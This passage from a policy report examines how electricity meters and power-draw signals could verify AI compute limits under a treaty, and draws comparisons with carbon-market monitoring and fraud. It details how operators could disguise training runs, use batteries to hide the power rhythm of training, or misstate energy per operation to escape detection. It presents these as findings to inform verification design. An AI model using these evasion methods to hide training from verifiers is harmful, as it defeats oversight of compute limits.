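All these calculations use only the total energy over a period. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests on a single chip whether changes in power draw over time reveal the kind of work being done.

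### From one chip to a data center

Kimpson and colleagues describe how to extend their single-chip bound to a whole facility as an open question, but multiplying it by a million gives a sense of scale. A 1 GW site with a million H100s could perform at most about 3.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year. With every check and assumption in the table in place, the operator could still hide 5.9% of that, or about 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is almost twice the highest limit in any of the treaty proposals.

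| Worst-case β | Covert operations at the 1 GW site in a year |
|---|---|
| 1.16 | 3.7 × 10²⁸ |
| 0.34 | 1.1 × 10²⁸ |
| 0.071 | 2.2 × 10²⁷ |
| 0.059 | 1.9 × 10²⁷ |

At the lowest of these rates, covert work would reach 10²⁷ operations in a little over six months and 10²⁴ in less than five hours. Even a small percentage can therefore amount to a lot of training. At a 10 MW site, the same percentage would be about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations a year, well below the highest proposed limit but above the lowest two.

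The estimate is crude. It applies energy figures from the A100 to a newer chip and treats every covert operation as useful, although real training wastes some. On the other hand, the operator of a facility can distribute declared work unevenly, leaving some chips almost fully loaded and others almost idle. This isn't possible with a single chip, and the formula does not cover it.

A meter at the edge of the site also records power used for cooling and lost in conversion, whereas Kimpson and colleagues read energy from a counter inside the chip. Moving the meter even a short distance can change the reading. In two tests of the Swiss cluster at the same chip power limit, meters on the power rails above the racks recorded about 6% more than the racks' own meters had the year before. Richart and colleagues attribute the gap partly to fans and networking equipment connected to the rails, and partly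 to less precise readings from the rack meters. A verifier can reduce this uncertainty by measuring closer to the chips. But according to Baker and colleagues, precise readings from individual chips might require modified servers with thousands of small sensors, while a few standard meters might suffice for a whole data center.

A chip may also perform more operations than a treaty counts. During training, developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator who declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. The extra operations are legitimate and use energy, so a verifier has to allow for them, but an operator could overstate the amount of recalculation to hide other work. Baker and colleagues suggest capping the ratio of performed to counted operations, but note that a strict cap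 would make training considerably less efficient.

### A cap that assumes the most efficient use

A meter can put an absolute upper limit on computation. Every operation uses some energy, so a site cannot have performed more operations than the energy it consumed divided by the lowest possible energy per operation. Calculating this limit doesn't require declarations, re-running computations or knowing the clock speed. A treaty could set its energy cap low enough that even the most efficient operator would stay under the compute limit.

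An energy cap that guarantees a compute limit would hold honest developers well below that limit, because ordinary training uses far more energy per operation than the most efficient use would. At a minimum of 0.51 picojoules per operation, guaranteeing that nobody exceeds 10²⁷ operations would require a cap of 142 GWh. At 2.5 picojoules per FLOP, the figure for H100s in the previous section's worked example, an honest developer could perform only about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP with that energy.

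| Limit to guarantee | Energy cap | Average power if spread over a year | Honest training possible under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 0.14 GWh | 16 kW | 2 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 10²⁵ operations | 1.4 GWh | 160 kW | 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁶ operations | 14 GWh | 1.6 MW | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 10²⁷ operations | 142 GWh | 16 MW | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

Honest developers would thus get about a fifth of the nominal limit. Measurements of the A100 suggest a similar loss. Developers would get 23–46% of the limit with plain 16-bit multiplication, at 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, and 16–20% with the realistic AI work, at 2.54 to 3.21 picojoules.

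A factor of five is tolerable given that the proposed limits themselves differ by a factor of a thousand. Negotiators could also set the cap at 694 GWh, which would let honest developers reach 10²⁷ FLOP, but the treaty would then guarantee only that nobody exceeded about 5 × 10²⁷.

Relying on the meter alone is much more restrictive at a site that also does other work. A 1 GW data center running at full power would use up 142 GWh in six days. The verifier would have to hold such a site's average draw to 16 MW, less than 2% of its capacity, to be sure from the meter alone that it had not performed 10²⁷ operations in a year. That cap would eliminate nearly all inference along with the forbidden training. Under the strictest proposed limit, the allowance would be 16 kW, enough to power 16 H100s. An operator who wanted more electricity would have to show what the extra was for, and the verifier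 would again need a way to check declared work.

An energy cap also adds little to a simple count of the chips unless it keeps the site well below full power. A year's electricity at 1 GW could power at most 6.2 × 10²⁸ operations at 0.51 picojoules each. A million H100s running 8-bit work at their peak rate could perform about 6.3 × 10²⁸ operations in that year.

The safe conversion factor would also have to change with each generation of chips. A Blackwell chip that performed 4-bit operations at the measured rate of 7.7 × 10¹⁵ per second while drawing 1,200 watts would use about 0.16 picojoules per operation. Under an energy cap based on that figure, a developer training in 16-bit format at 2 picojoules per FLOP could perform only 8% of the operations nominally allowed. Developers could recover some of the loss by switching to 4-bit training, but a treaty that counted all operations equally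 would count a 4-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, although the arithmetic is very different.

Baker and colleagues describe less severe conservative estimates. The verifier could assume the best efficiency that operators achieve in practice instead of the physical maximum, and could help less efficient operators reach it, perhaps with compensation. In one version, the verifier uses the meters only to count the hours when chips are active, then checks whether the declared work would have filled those hours if run efficiently. Without help to improve efficiency, an honest but inefficient operator might be unable to account for all the computing time. This problem could be common, since chip utilization ranges from below 1% to around 90%.

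Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown of the facility as the last resort when monitoring leaves too much doubt. Leaving the chips idle is not enough. Even with no declared work, the formula gives a β of 0.26, because an idle A100's power draw varies enough to hide some computation. If the operator disconnects the chips and no other supply reaches them, a meter reading of zero rules out any computation.

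## Whether power readings can tell training from other work

If a treaty limits training but allows inference, an operator can declare that a site only runs finished models, and the verifier has to check this. A monthly energy total can't show which work a site is doing, because both kinds use energy on the same chips. Readings of how power changes from moment to moment are more informative, and researchers published three tests of them in 2026.

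### The rhythm of synchronized training

When thousands of chips train one model, each chip processes different data and calculates how the weights should change. The chips then exchange results so that they all begin the next step with the same weights, which means they must all wait for the slowest chip. *EasyRider* (2026), which presents a design for steadying the power draw of training racks, describes the chips as working "in near lockstep". They all draw high power while they compute and less while they communicate.

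*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this cycle with values from published measurements. In the model, each step lasts about 0.7 to 2 seconds, computing fills 55–80% of the step, and power falls by about 30% during the exchange. The cycle is barely visible when a chip trains alone, because it has no others to wait for. On one A100 drawing about 370 watts, training steps changed the power by only a few watts.

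Inference has no such shared rhythm because a server handles many requests at once, and they start and finish at different times. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a collection of power recordings from AI chips, still shows repeated power swings during steady serving, as chips alternate between processing prompts and writing answers. A detector therefore has to look for swings that repeat at a regular rate.

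### Detection at the facility meter

Power records from whole AI data centers are proprietary, so Kimpson and colleagues simulated them. In their simulated data center, one main job made up 90% of the AI load, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs made up the rest. The detector used five minutes of readings to classify the main job as training or inference.

The rate of training steps drifts, because overheated chips or congested network links can slow a run for anything from seconds to hours. To follow the drift, the researchers borrowed a method from sonar. It divides the recording into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strong each frequency is in each frame. It then searches for the sequence of frequencies, one per frame, with the highest score:

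score = average over frames of log(power at the chosen frequency ÷ median power in the search band) − a penalty for jumps between frames

A real training rhythm scores well because it stays strong while its frequency drifts slowly. Random fluctuations may be strong in one frame but rarely continue into the next. The researchers set the alarm threshold so that only 1% of simulated inference recordings exceeded it. The method then detected every training run with little drift and 96% of those with the most drift. A simpler test for one fixed frequency detected 98% of runs without drift but only 23% of those with moderate drift.

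The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Billing meters, which typically record a total every 15 to 60 minutes, would miss the rhythm, so the verifier would have to install its own instruments. These could be as simple as a sensor clamped around an input cable.

A 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute recording would produce almost three false alarms a day at an honest site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore add up the evidence from successive recordings and raise an alarm only when the total is very unlikely for a site without a large training run. They designed this test to falsely flag at most one honest site in a thousand, however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, it raised three false alarms.

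### Detection at the chip

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested only one chip, an Nvidia H200. They clamped a probe around its power cables and took 10 million readings a second. Their 930 genuine recordings, each five seconds long, cover 17 openly available models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and other computation with 97% accuracy, including for models that were not in its training data.

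The probe detects a different signal than the facility meter does, a brief dip in power at the end of each training step. The dip occurs while the chip updates the weights, which mostly involves moving data in and out of memory. Inference never changes the weights, so it lacks this dip.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used sensors that Nvidia already builds into its chips to record nine values every second, including power, temperature, clock speed and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, with up to eight chips working together. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy across all runs. It was at least 99.4% accurate on undisguised work when tested on types of chip it had not been trained on.

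These on-chip readings need no new sensors, but the operator's own software reports them and could send false ones. Rahman and Tajdari assume protected hardware that prevents this. They say it would need a tamper-resistant way to read the sensors, a signed channel to the verifier, and proof that nobody has altered the monitoring software. An external probe avoids false reports but requires physical access to the chips, and probably a continuous presence on site.

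### How often disguised training escapes

An operator who knows how a detector works can change a training run so that it looks more like other work. All three studies tested such disguises.

| Study | Main result | Hardest disguise | Cost of disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 96% of undisguised runs detected | 27% detected in five minutes, 87% within a day | 93% more computation |
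| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy on genuine recordings | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule | 28–69% of training speed, across four disguises |
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% accuracy on the whole collection | 42.6% detected | No figure |

Most disguises failed against the facility meter. Kimpson and colleagues tested eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings in all, and the detector caught at least 95% of runs at 43 of them. The strongest disguise, a variant they tested separately, escaped detection in 73% of five-minute recordings. The cumulative test caught 44% of these runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Monitoring for longer would not have exposed most of the remaining 13%, because their recordings looked too much like those of an honest site for the evidence to build up.

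The 93% overhead comes from training a 30-million-parameter language model to the same error with and without the disguise. After the researchers tuned the settings for both versions, the disguised run still needed 81% more computation. Frontier models are many thousands of times larger, and nobody has checked whether the overhead is similar for them.

Rahman and Tajdari ran five rounds in which they invented disguises and then retrained the classifier. New disguises often worked at first, but after retraining, the classifier caught every kind it had been trained on. When the researchers withheld one kind of disguise from training, the classifier caught 95.2% of that kind on average. The average fell to 92.2% when they included disguises designed by someone who could inspect an earlier version of the classifier. The 42.6% result comes from those disguises.

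The hardest cases in both chip studies involved a light form of fine-tuning that changes only a small share of a model's weights. These cases are a poor guide to pre-training a frontier model, which changes all the weights and needs many chips. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught at least 99.6% of disguised runs that used several chips, even when its training data did not include the disguise. Gargiulo and Kulp's best result against the light fine-tuning might not hold for a new disguise, because they designed the extra rule for the clue this one left behind.

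Rahman and Tajdari argue that the verifier has the physical advantage in the long run. For the same amount of text, training takes about three times as much computation as inference, and no disguise can remove the extra work without preventing the model from learning. But to use this fact, a verifier has to know how much text the chips processed. Neither a power meter nor the on-chip sensors record that, so the verifier would need the operator's records or another source.

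### Honest sites that look like training

The facility detector picks up any regular rhythm in power draw. Kimpson and colleagues tested it and several more elaborate classifiers on five loads other than model training, including inference requests arriving at regular intervals, a repetitive non-AI program, and a fluctuation caused by power-control hardware. Every classifier labeled at least 97% of these recordings as training. No power meter can distinguish two loads with the same power draw over time, so better instruments would not solve this problem.

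Some of these loads could be common at honest sites. A company that runs a model over a large batch of documents, or tests it on thousands of questions, may repeat similar work at a steady rate. Kimpson and colleagues suggest keeping a list of known harmless rhythms for each facility, as physicists do for gravitational-wave detectors. Compiling the list would require access to the site, and a dishonest operator who knew what was on the list could exploit it.

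A verifier that monitors individual chips would also get many false alarms at a large site. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of recordings that contained no training. If the same rate applied to a site with a million chips running inference, the classifier would wrongly flag about 30,000 of them at any moment. The verifier could look for groups of chips that are flagged together, but Rahman and Tajdari did not test more than eight chips at a time.

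The training half of the simulation draws on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues wrote the inference half themselves and have not compared it with recordings from a real facility. If real inference is more regular than their model assumes, their detector will raise more false alarms. They plan to measure training on many chips with an external meter, but do not yet have the equipment.

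The simulation also did not test training runs that use only a small share of the power at a very large site. The main training run always made up at least 20% of the AI load, but a run of 10²⁶ FLOP spread over 100 days would draw about 29 MW, or 3% of the power at a 1 GW site.

### Batteries that smooth the load

Data centers have good reasons to remove the rhythm that the facility detector needs. Grid operators must constantly balance supply and demand, and a large training run can change demand by many megawatts within a second. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) warns that such jumps can cause damaging vibrations in generators. According to *EasyRider*, authorities have refused permission for some new data centers because training might cause instability. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) describes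 recommendations to limit how strongly a data center's demand may oscillate as a condition of connecting to the grid.

Batteries can meet such limits by charging while the chips communicate and discharging while they compute. *EasyRider* shows a battery-backed rack stretching millisecond power changes over 30 seconds or more, which would flatten a one-second cycle. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) points out that the equipment is expensive and that frequent cycling wears out the batteries. Smoothing the load well is still an open engineering problem, according to *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026). But if an operator has already paid for batteries to satisfy the grid, the same batteries would hide training at no extra cost.

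Kimpson and colleagues found that smoothing that halved the strength of the rhythm lowered detection by at most two percentage points. When they removed almost all of the rhythm near the middle of its usual frequency range, detection fell to between 45% and 63%. They did not simulate a battery large enough to flatten the load completely, but they expect it would erase the signal at the main meter.

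They propose putting a second meter between the battery and the chips, where the load is still uneven. A meter on the battery would also work, because a battery that cancels the rhythm has to charge and discharge in time with it. Either approach is simple if one large battery serves the whole site. But *EasyRider* and the active filter design both put the smoothing equipment inside each rack, so the verifier would need a meter in every rack, or at least in a random sample of them. With 72 chips to a rack, a cluster of 83,000 chips would have more than 1,100 racks. Grid rules could therefore make verification more intrusive, because it would need meters inside the building instead of a single meter at the edge of the site.

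### Reinforcement learning

All three studies concern training in which chips spend most of their time calculating changes to the weights. In reinforcement learning, chips instead spend most of their time generating the attempts that the model learns from, using the same computation as answering a user. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that generation accounted for 91% of reinforcement learning time for a mathematics model and 84% for a coding model.

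In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured the energy used to develop Olmo 3, a family of openly available models. Generating text took 87% of the energy in the larger reasoning model's own post-training stages, which were mainly reinforcement learning. They call this work "functionally identical to large-scale inference deployment". The chips that adjusted the weights sat idle about 75% of the time, waiting for text, and drew 130–220 watts each, while the chips generating the text drew about 600 watts.

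Reinforcement learning also differs from ordinary training in its timing. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang, 2026) describes setups in which generation and training take turns on the same chips, and others in which they use separate groups of chips that either wait for each other or work at the same time. When they take turns, a round can't end until the model has finished its longest response, so the length of a round varies with the length of the responses. Olmo 3's responses averaged more than 10,000 tokens, which take far longer to generate than the cycles of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds that the facility detector searches for. The weight updates may still produce their own rhythm, but it would come from the chips that use the least power. None of the three detection studies tested reinforcement learning.

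For Olmo 3, this gap would have mattered little. The reasoning model's own post-training used 98 MWh, or about 6% of the roughly 1,610 MWh that went into the finished model, while pre-training used 1,423 MWh. Frontier companies probably devote a larger share to reinforcement learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a "massive shift" toward it after years of mainly scaling up pre-training. Exact shares are hard to find, and Epoch AI calls the public data on scaling reinforcement learning thin. If reinforcement learning took half of a model's training energy, and generation took 87% of that half, about 43% of the total would go to work that resembles inference.

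Before training starts, developers also generate text to use as training data. For Olmo 3, this took 4.9 million chip-hours on a separate supercomputer. Morrison and colleagues' emissions estimate implies that it used about 2,000 MWh, slightly more than all the project's final training runs combined. Nearly all of this work would presumably have looked like inference on a power meter.

Reinforcement learning can improve a model considerably even when pre-training has not advanced. Pre-training loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) discusses a proposal to base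 limits on pre-training loss, and warns that limiting pre-training alone could encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning. A treaty that counted only work with the rhythm of synchronized training would create the same incentive.

Treaty drafters therefore have to decide whether generating text for training counts as training. If it doesn't, most of the energy used in reinforcement learning falls outside the limit. If it does, the verifier has to find out how the text was used, because power draw is the same whether the text goes to a customer or into a training program. That use can also change later, since a company may store its customers' conversations and decide months afterward to train on them. The verifier would need records of what the chips produced and where the data went.

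### Combining detection with an energy total

Detecting training from power readings could make an energy limit much less restrictive for inference. With only a meter total, a verifier would have to limit a 1 GW site to an average of 16 MW to rule out 10²⁷ operations in a year. If the site declares that it does no training, and months of fast readings show no training rhythm, a treaty could reasonably allow it far more electricity. Most inference could then continue unrestricted, at some risk that well-disguised training runs or reinforcement learning might go undetected.

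Metering total energy makes it harder to disguise a training run. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP that would normally use 69 GWh would need about 134 GWh if the disguise required 93% more computation. That would exceed a tight energy allowance, but an operator with a large allowance for inference could still do it.

Detection is more useful when the limit is higher, because larger runs take longer. At 40% utilization, a disguised run of 10²⁷ FLOP at Colossus 2 would take about 50 days instead of 26, so a detector that usually raises the alarm within a day would leave time to stop it. A disguised run of 10²⁴ FLOP there would take only about 73 minutes, and in the simulation, fewer than half of the best-disguised runs set off the alarm within an hour. Under the strictest proposed ban, the verifier would often learn of a violation only after the run was complete.

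Sites allowed to do some training are harder to monitor. The rhythm of the power readings depends on how long each step takes, so a permitted run of 10²⁵ FLOP and a forbidden run of 10²⁷ FLOP can look the same in a five-minute recording. To estimate the size of a run, the verifier has to use the energy total, which bounds computation only loosely if the operator is trying to deceive. Neither measurement identifies the model or shows whether the run continues earlier work from another site. To learn these things, the verifier has to inspect the operator's records and rerun samples of the declared work.

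## What carbon markets show about measuring and verifying a limit

For two decades, governments have used carbon markets to limit greenhouse gas emissions. Like the proposed electricity limit, these markets restrict a physical quantity at privately run sites whose operators gain by underreporting it. Some have produced data that regulators can rely on, but in others companies invented measurements or earned credits for reductions that never happened.

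### How a cap-and-trade system works

The EU Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005, covers about 40% of the EU's greenhouse gas emissions. The EU sets a cap, the total amount that all the covered sites may emit, and lowers it every year. It issues one allowance for each tonne under the cap. According to the European Commission's *The functioning of the European carbon market in 2024* (2025), the EU issued 1.39 billion allowances for power, heat, industry and shipping in 2024, and the figure for 2026 is 1.19 billion. Governments auction some allowances and give others away, partly to keep industries from moving abroad. Companies can trade them, so a company that can cut emissions cheaply may sell its spare allowances to one that can't.

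For a single site, such as a cement works, the yearly cycle has five steps:

1. The operator writes a monitoring plan describing how it will measure each source of emissions, and the national regulator approves it. The operator can't later switch to whichever method gives the lowest figure.
2. The operator monitors its emissions throughout the year according to the plan.
3. The operator adds up the year's emissions in a report, and an independent verifier accredited by a national body checks it. The report is due by March 31 of the following year.
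4. By September 30, the operator surrenders (hands back) one allowance for each tonne it emitted.
5. An operator who is short of allowances pays a penalty of €100 for each missing tonne, adjusted for inflation.

An operator that pays the penalty must still surrender the missing allowances, as Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency explains in *Stationary Operators*. The EU's auction revenue for 2024 implies an average price of about €65 per allowance, so failing to comply cost at least two and a half times as much as complying.

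### Continuous measurement at American power plants

Carbon dioxide is unusually easy to measure at a power plant because most of it leaves through a smokestack. Continuous emission monitoring systems measure the concentration of a gas in the stack and how fast it flows out. The US rule on these systems, as reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, requires them to run whenever the plant burns fuel, except during tasks such as calibration and repair. Plants that use them for carbon dioxide calculate their hourly emissions. The rule also specifies certification tests, quality checks and ways to account for missing data. Some plants may instead calculate their emissions from how much fuel they burn and its measured carbon content.

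The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), a group of northeastern US states that jointly cap carbon dioxide from power plants, relies on these data. According to RGGI's *Emissions* page, plants file their data with the US Environmental Protection Agency, and a computer system automatically transfers the figures to the states' allowance accounts, so no consultant has to prepare a separate estimate. RGGI (2024) reports that 221 of 222 power plants met their obligations for 2021 to 2023, and that those 221 produced 99.9% of the covered emissions.

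A regulator can check a plant's carbon dioxide emissions in two largely independent ways, by measuring the gas it emits or the fuel it burns. An operator who falsified the stack readings would also have to falsify the fuel records to match, and the fuel supplier keeps its own records.

### Calculated emissions in Europe

Few European sites measure their emissions directly. Of the 8,704 power, heat and industrial installations in the EU system in 2024, only 274 used continuous monitoring. Most of the others calculated their emissions. For a site that burns fuel, the calculation is:

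carbon dioxide = fuel burned × carbon content × share of the carbon that burns × 44/12

The last factor converts a mass of carbon into the mass of carbon dioxide it forms. For common fuels, operators in Ireland must use standard emission factors that the country's EPA updates every year. The method works because burning does not create or destroy carbon atoms. A regulator that knows how much fuel a plant burned and what the fuel contained can therefore calculate the emissions to within a small margin.

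The EU demands more accuracy from larger sites. Any site that emits more than 50,000 tonnes a year must use the most accurate methods for its main sources, unless it can show that this is technically infeasible or unreasonably expensive. The European Commission reports that 97 of the largest sites used this exception for at least one measurement in 2024.

Operators responsible for more than 99% of emissions from power, manufacturing and aviation met their obligations on time that year. Regulators fined 31 installations for surrendering too few allowances. They also recorded 47 breaches of emissions obligations, which led to 36 penalties totaling €476.5 million.

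These figures show that operators surrendered allowances for the emissions they reported, but not that the reports were correct. Operators choose their own verifiers, and national regulators differ widely in how closely they check the reports. The European Commission's *Technical information* (2025), an annex to its main report, lists the share of installations' reports that each regulator analyzed in detail. Sweden analyzed 5%, Bulgaria 10% and Germany 27%, while 14 of the 24 regulators that gave a figure analyzed all of them. Across the system, regulators rejected 37 reports that verifiers had approved. If an operator files no report, or the verifier can't confirm it, the regulator makes a conservative estimate so that operators don't gain by withholding data. Regulators did this for 62 installations in 2024.

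In *The joint impact of the European Union emissions trading system*, Dechezleprêtre, Nachtigall and Venmans (2022) provide stronger evidence that the system works. They used emissions data from national pollution registries in France, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom. Because the system covers only sites above certain sizes, they could match regulated sites with similar unregulated ones and compare their changes in emissions. They estimate that the system cut emissions by about 10% between 2005 and 2012, with no significant effect on regulated companies' profits or employment.

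This estimate is much smaller than the 50% fall in emissions from power and industry between 2005 and 2024, but that figure covers a different period and also includes the effects of other policies and economic changes. The comparison with unregulated sites still suggests that companies emitted less because of the limit.

### Falsified coal samples in China

China's national carbon market opened in July 2021 and at first covered only the power sector. From October to December that year, the environment ministry sent 31 inspection teams around the country to check companies' reported emissions, according to Dialogue Earth. In March 2022 the ministry published evidence of negligence and fraud at four consulting and testing companies.

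The South China Morning Post reported that the ministry accused one of them, Zhongtan Nengtou, of "making false coal samples". China Daily described a testing institute in Liaoning province that issued monthly reports even when power companies had not supplied samples every month. At SinoCarbon, a verification company, the employees who signed reports had not taken part in the verification. The company also ignored falsified test results and obvious calculation errors.

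The fraud concerned the carbon content of coal. Power companies had to send coal samples to a laboratory every month. If they did not, the government calculated their emissions using a default value of 0.03356 tonnes of carbon per gigajoule of heat. S&P Global (2022) reports that some companies falsified samples or reports to avoid this value, which was about 30% above the standard international figure for bituminous coal, roughly 0.026.

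A plant that burned a million tonnes of coal a year, at 25 gigajoules per tonne, would emit about 2.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide by the standard figure. The government would charge it for 3.1 million tonnes at the default value. With allowances at about 50 yuan each, acceptable laboratory reports could save the plant more than 30 million yuan (over $4 million) a year.

A punitive default value is supposed to encourage operators to measure. In China it also encouraged them to fabricate measurements, because the regulator could not quickly tell a real sample from a false one. The ministry lowered the default in June 2022, which reduced that incentive.

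In May 2024, new regulations from the State Council, China's cabinet, raised the fine for false reporting. The earlier maximum was 30,000 yuan, about a thousandth of what the plant in the example could save. The fine is now five to ten times the illegal gains, or between 500,000 and 2 million yuan if the gains were small or absent. The regulations also forbid a company from both preparing and reviewing emissions reports in the same province.

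### Credits against a hypothetical baseline

Carbon credits have a worse record than allowances. An allowance permits a site under a cap to emit a tonne. A credit rewards a project, often in a place with no cap, for preventing a tonne of emissions:

credits = estimated emissions without the project − emissions with the project

A project's baseline is an estimate of what would have happened without the project. Nobody can measure it, because it describes events that did not happen. The developer who proposes the baseline earns more credits if it is high.

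Waste gases from chemical plants show how this can go wrong. HFC-23, a by-product of making a refrigerant, and SF6, an industrial gas, warm the climate thousands of times more than the same mass of carbon dioxide. A plant that destroyed a tonne of either could earn thousands of credits, worth far more than the gas cost to destroy. Joint Implementation, a mechanism of the Kyoto Protocol, let industrialized countries buy such credits from projects in other industrialized countries and count them toward their own targets.

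*Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) found that all the Russian plants that took part raised their output of waste gas to unprecedented levels once they could earn credits from the increase. Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts* adds that three large projects had removed safeguards from their project documents in 2011. The plants destroyed gas, but they would not have produced so much of it without the credits. More accurate gas meters would still have recorded the extra destruction, and the plants would have earned just as many credits.

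Similar plants in developing countries took part in another Kyoto program, the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM). *Perverse incentives under the CDM* reports that these plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for destroying it. According to Carbon Pulse, a later, more favorable study found that some plants had raised production in the years used to set their baselines and so received too many credits, while others received too few. The two errors may have canceled out overall.

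The problem extended well beyond waste gases. *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) estimates that about three-quarters of Joint Implementation credits probably did not represent additional reductions. Using these credits may have raised global emissions by about 600 million tonnes. International oversight was weak because national governments supervised 97% of the projects themselves, according to *Russia, Ukraine dodgy carbon offsets cost the climate* (Climate Home News).

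In *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024) combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects. Each study compared projects with a credible alternative, such as similar land or households outside them. The projects had received credits for almost a billion tonnes of emissions, about a fifth of all credits ever issued. Probst and colleagues estimate that less than 16% of these credits represented real reductions.

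| Type of project | What the baseline assumes | Credits that represented real reductions |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23 | The plant would have released the gas | 68% |
| Preventing deforestation | More of the forest would have disappeared | 25% |
| Destroying SF6 | The plant would have released the gas | 16% |
| Efficient cookstoves | Households would have burned more fuel | 11% |
| Wind power | Fossil-fuel plants would have generated the electricity | No statistically significant reduction |
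| Improved forest management | The forest would have stored less carbon | No statistically significant reduction |

The overall figure may not apply to the credits these studies left out, because many types of project had not been evaluated rigorously enough to include. But the weaknesses that Probst and colleagues identify are common to the whole approach. Developers could choose favorable data and make unrealistic assumptions, and the official methods often allowed credits for things that would have happened anyway. Outside auditors checked the projects before they received credits, but confirming that a developer followed the official method does not fix flaws in the method itself.

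### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Outside auditors also have a conflict of interest when the company they check can hire and dismiss them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested whether changing this arrangement would make auditors more honest. Their experiment covered air and water pollution, not carbon dioxide, at 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, most of them textile factories.

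Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors charged about $480 on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly $800, so some auditors probably skipped some of the required measurements.

The researchers randomly assigned about half of the plants to a reformed system, which changed four things:

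- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were close to the engineers' earned more. The most accurate half received about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

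To measure how honestly auditors reported under the old system, the engineers also repeated readings at some of the other plants. Auditors there had reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors placed 73% of plants just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of the permitted level, while the engineers found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

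The reforms reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some auditing companies worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at plants in the reformed system, so the change did not come merely from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Some false reporting remained, because auditors in the reformed system placed 39% of plants just under the particle limit, compared with 14% in the engineers' readings.

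Average pollution from the plants also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants improved. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits. It had used such penalties in the year before the experiment, cutting off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants.

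Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three reforms together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply at the start of the second year, when auditors were first paid for accuracy, which suggests that this payment had its own effect. The experiment also took place under a single government, and an auditor who checks a data center for a rival state may face much stronger pressure or larger bribes.

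Repeating a random sample of readings is the easiest of these reforms to copy for a metered limit. Inspectors could make unannounced visits to a random fifth of data centers and attach their own sensors beside the installed meters. This would expose false meter readings, but not a false description of what the chips were doing. Baker and colleagues apply the same logic in proposing to rerun a random sample of an operator's declared work.

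### Which kind of limit electricity would be

A cap on the total electricity used at a list of data centers would resemble the carbon markets that have worked best. The verifier would measure a physical flow at a known place, and the readings could go automatically to a register, as they do under RGGI. According to a European Commission (2022) guide, monitoring aims to ensure that "a tonne emitted is a tonne reported", and a good meter could ensure the equivalent for megawatt-hours.

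The case is weaker if the treaty limits computation and uses electricity to estimate it. The verifier then needs to know the energy used per operation, a conversion factor that plays the same role as the carbon content of coal did in China but varies much more. Companies in China committed fraud to avoid a default carbon content about 30% above the ordinary figure. On a single A100 chip, Kimpson and colleagues measured a 25-fold range in energy per operation, and a twofold range even when the verifier could confirm the number format.

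A cautious treaty would also create a stronger temptation to cheat than China's default did. If the treaty based its energy cap on the most efficient computing possible, an operator who persuaded the verifier to use an ordinary developer's energy per operation instead would get almost five times as much electricity. The operator could then exceed the permitted computation by running its chips more efficiently than declared. The verifier would need a way to check which number formats and clock speeds the operator used, just as Chinese regulators needed a way to check the coal.

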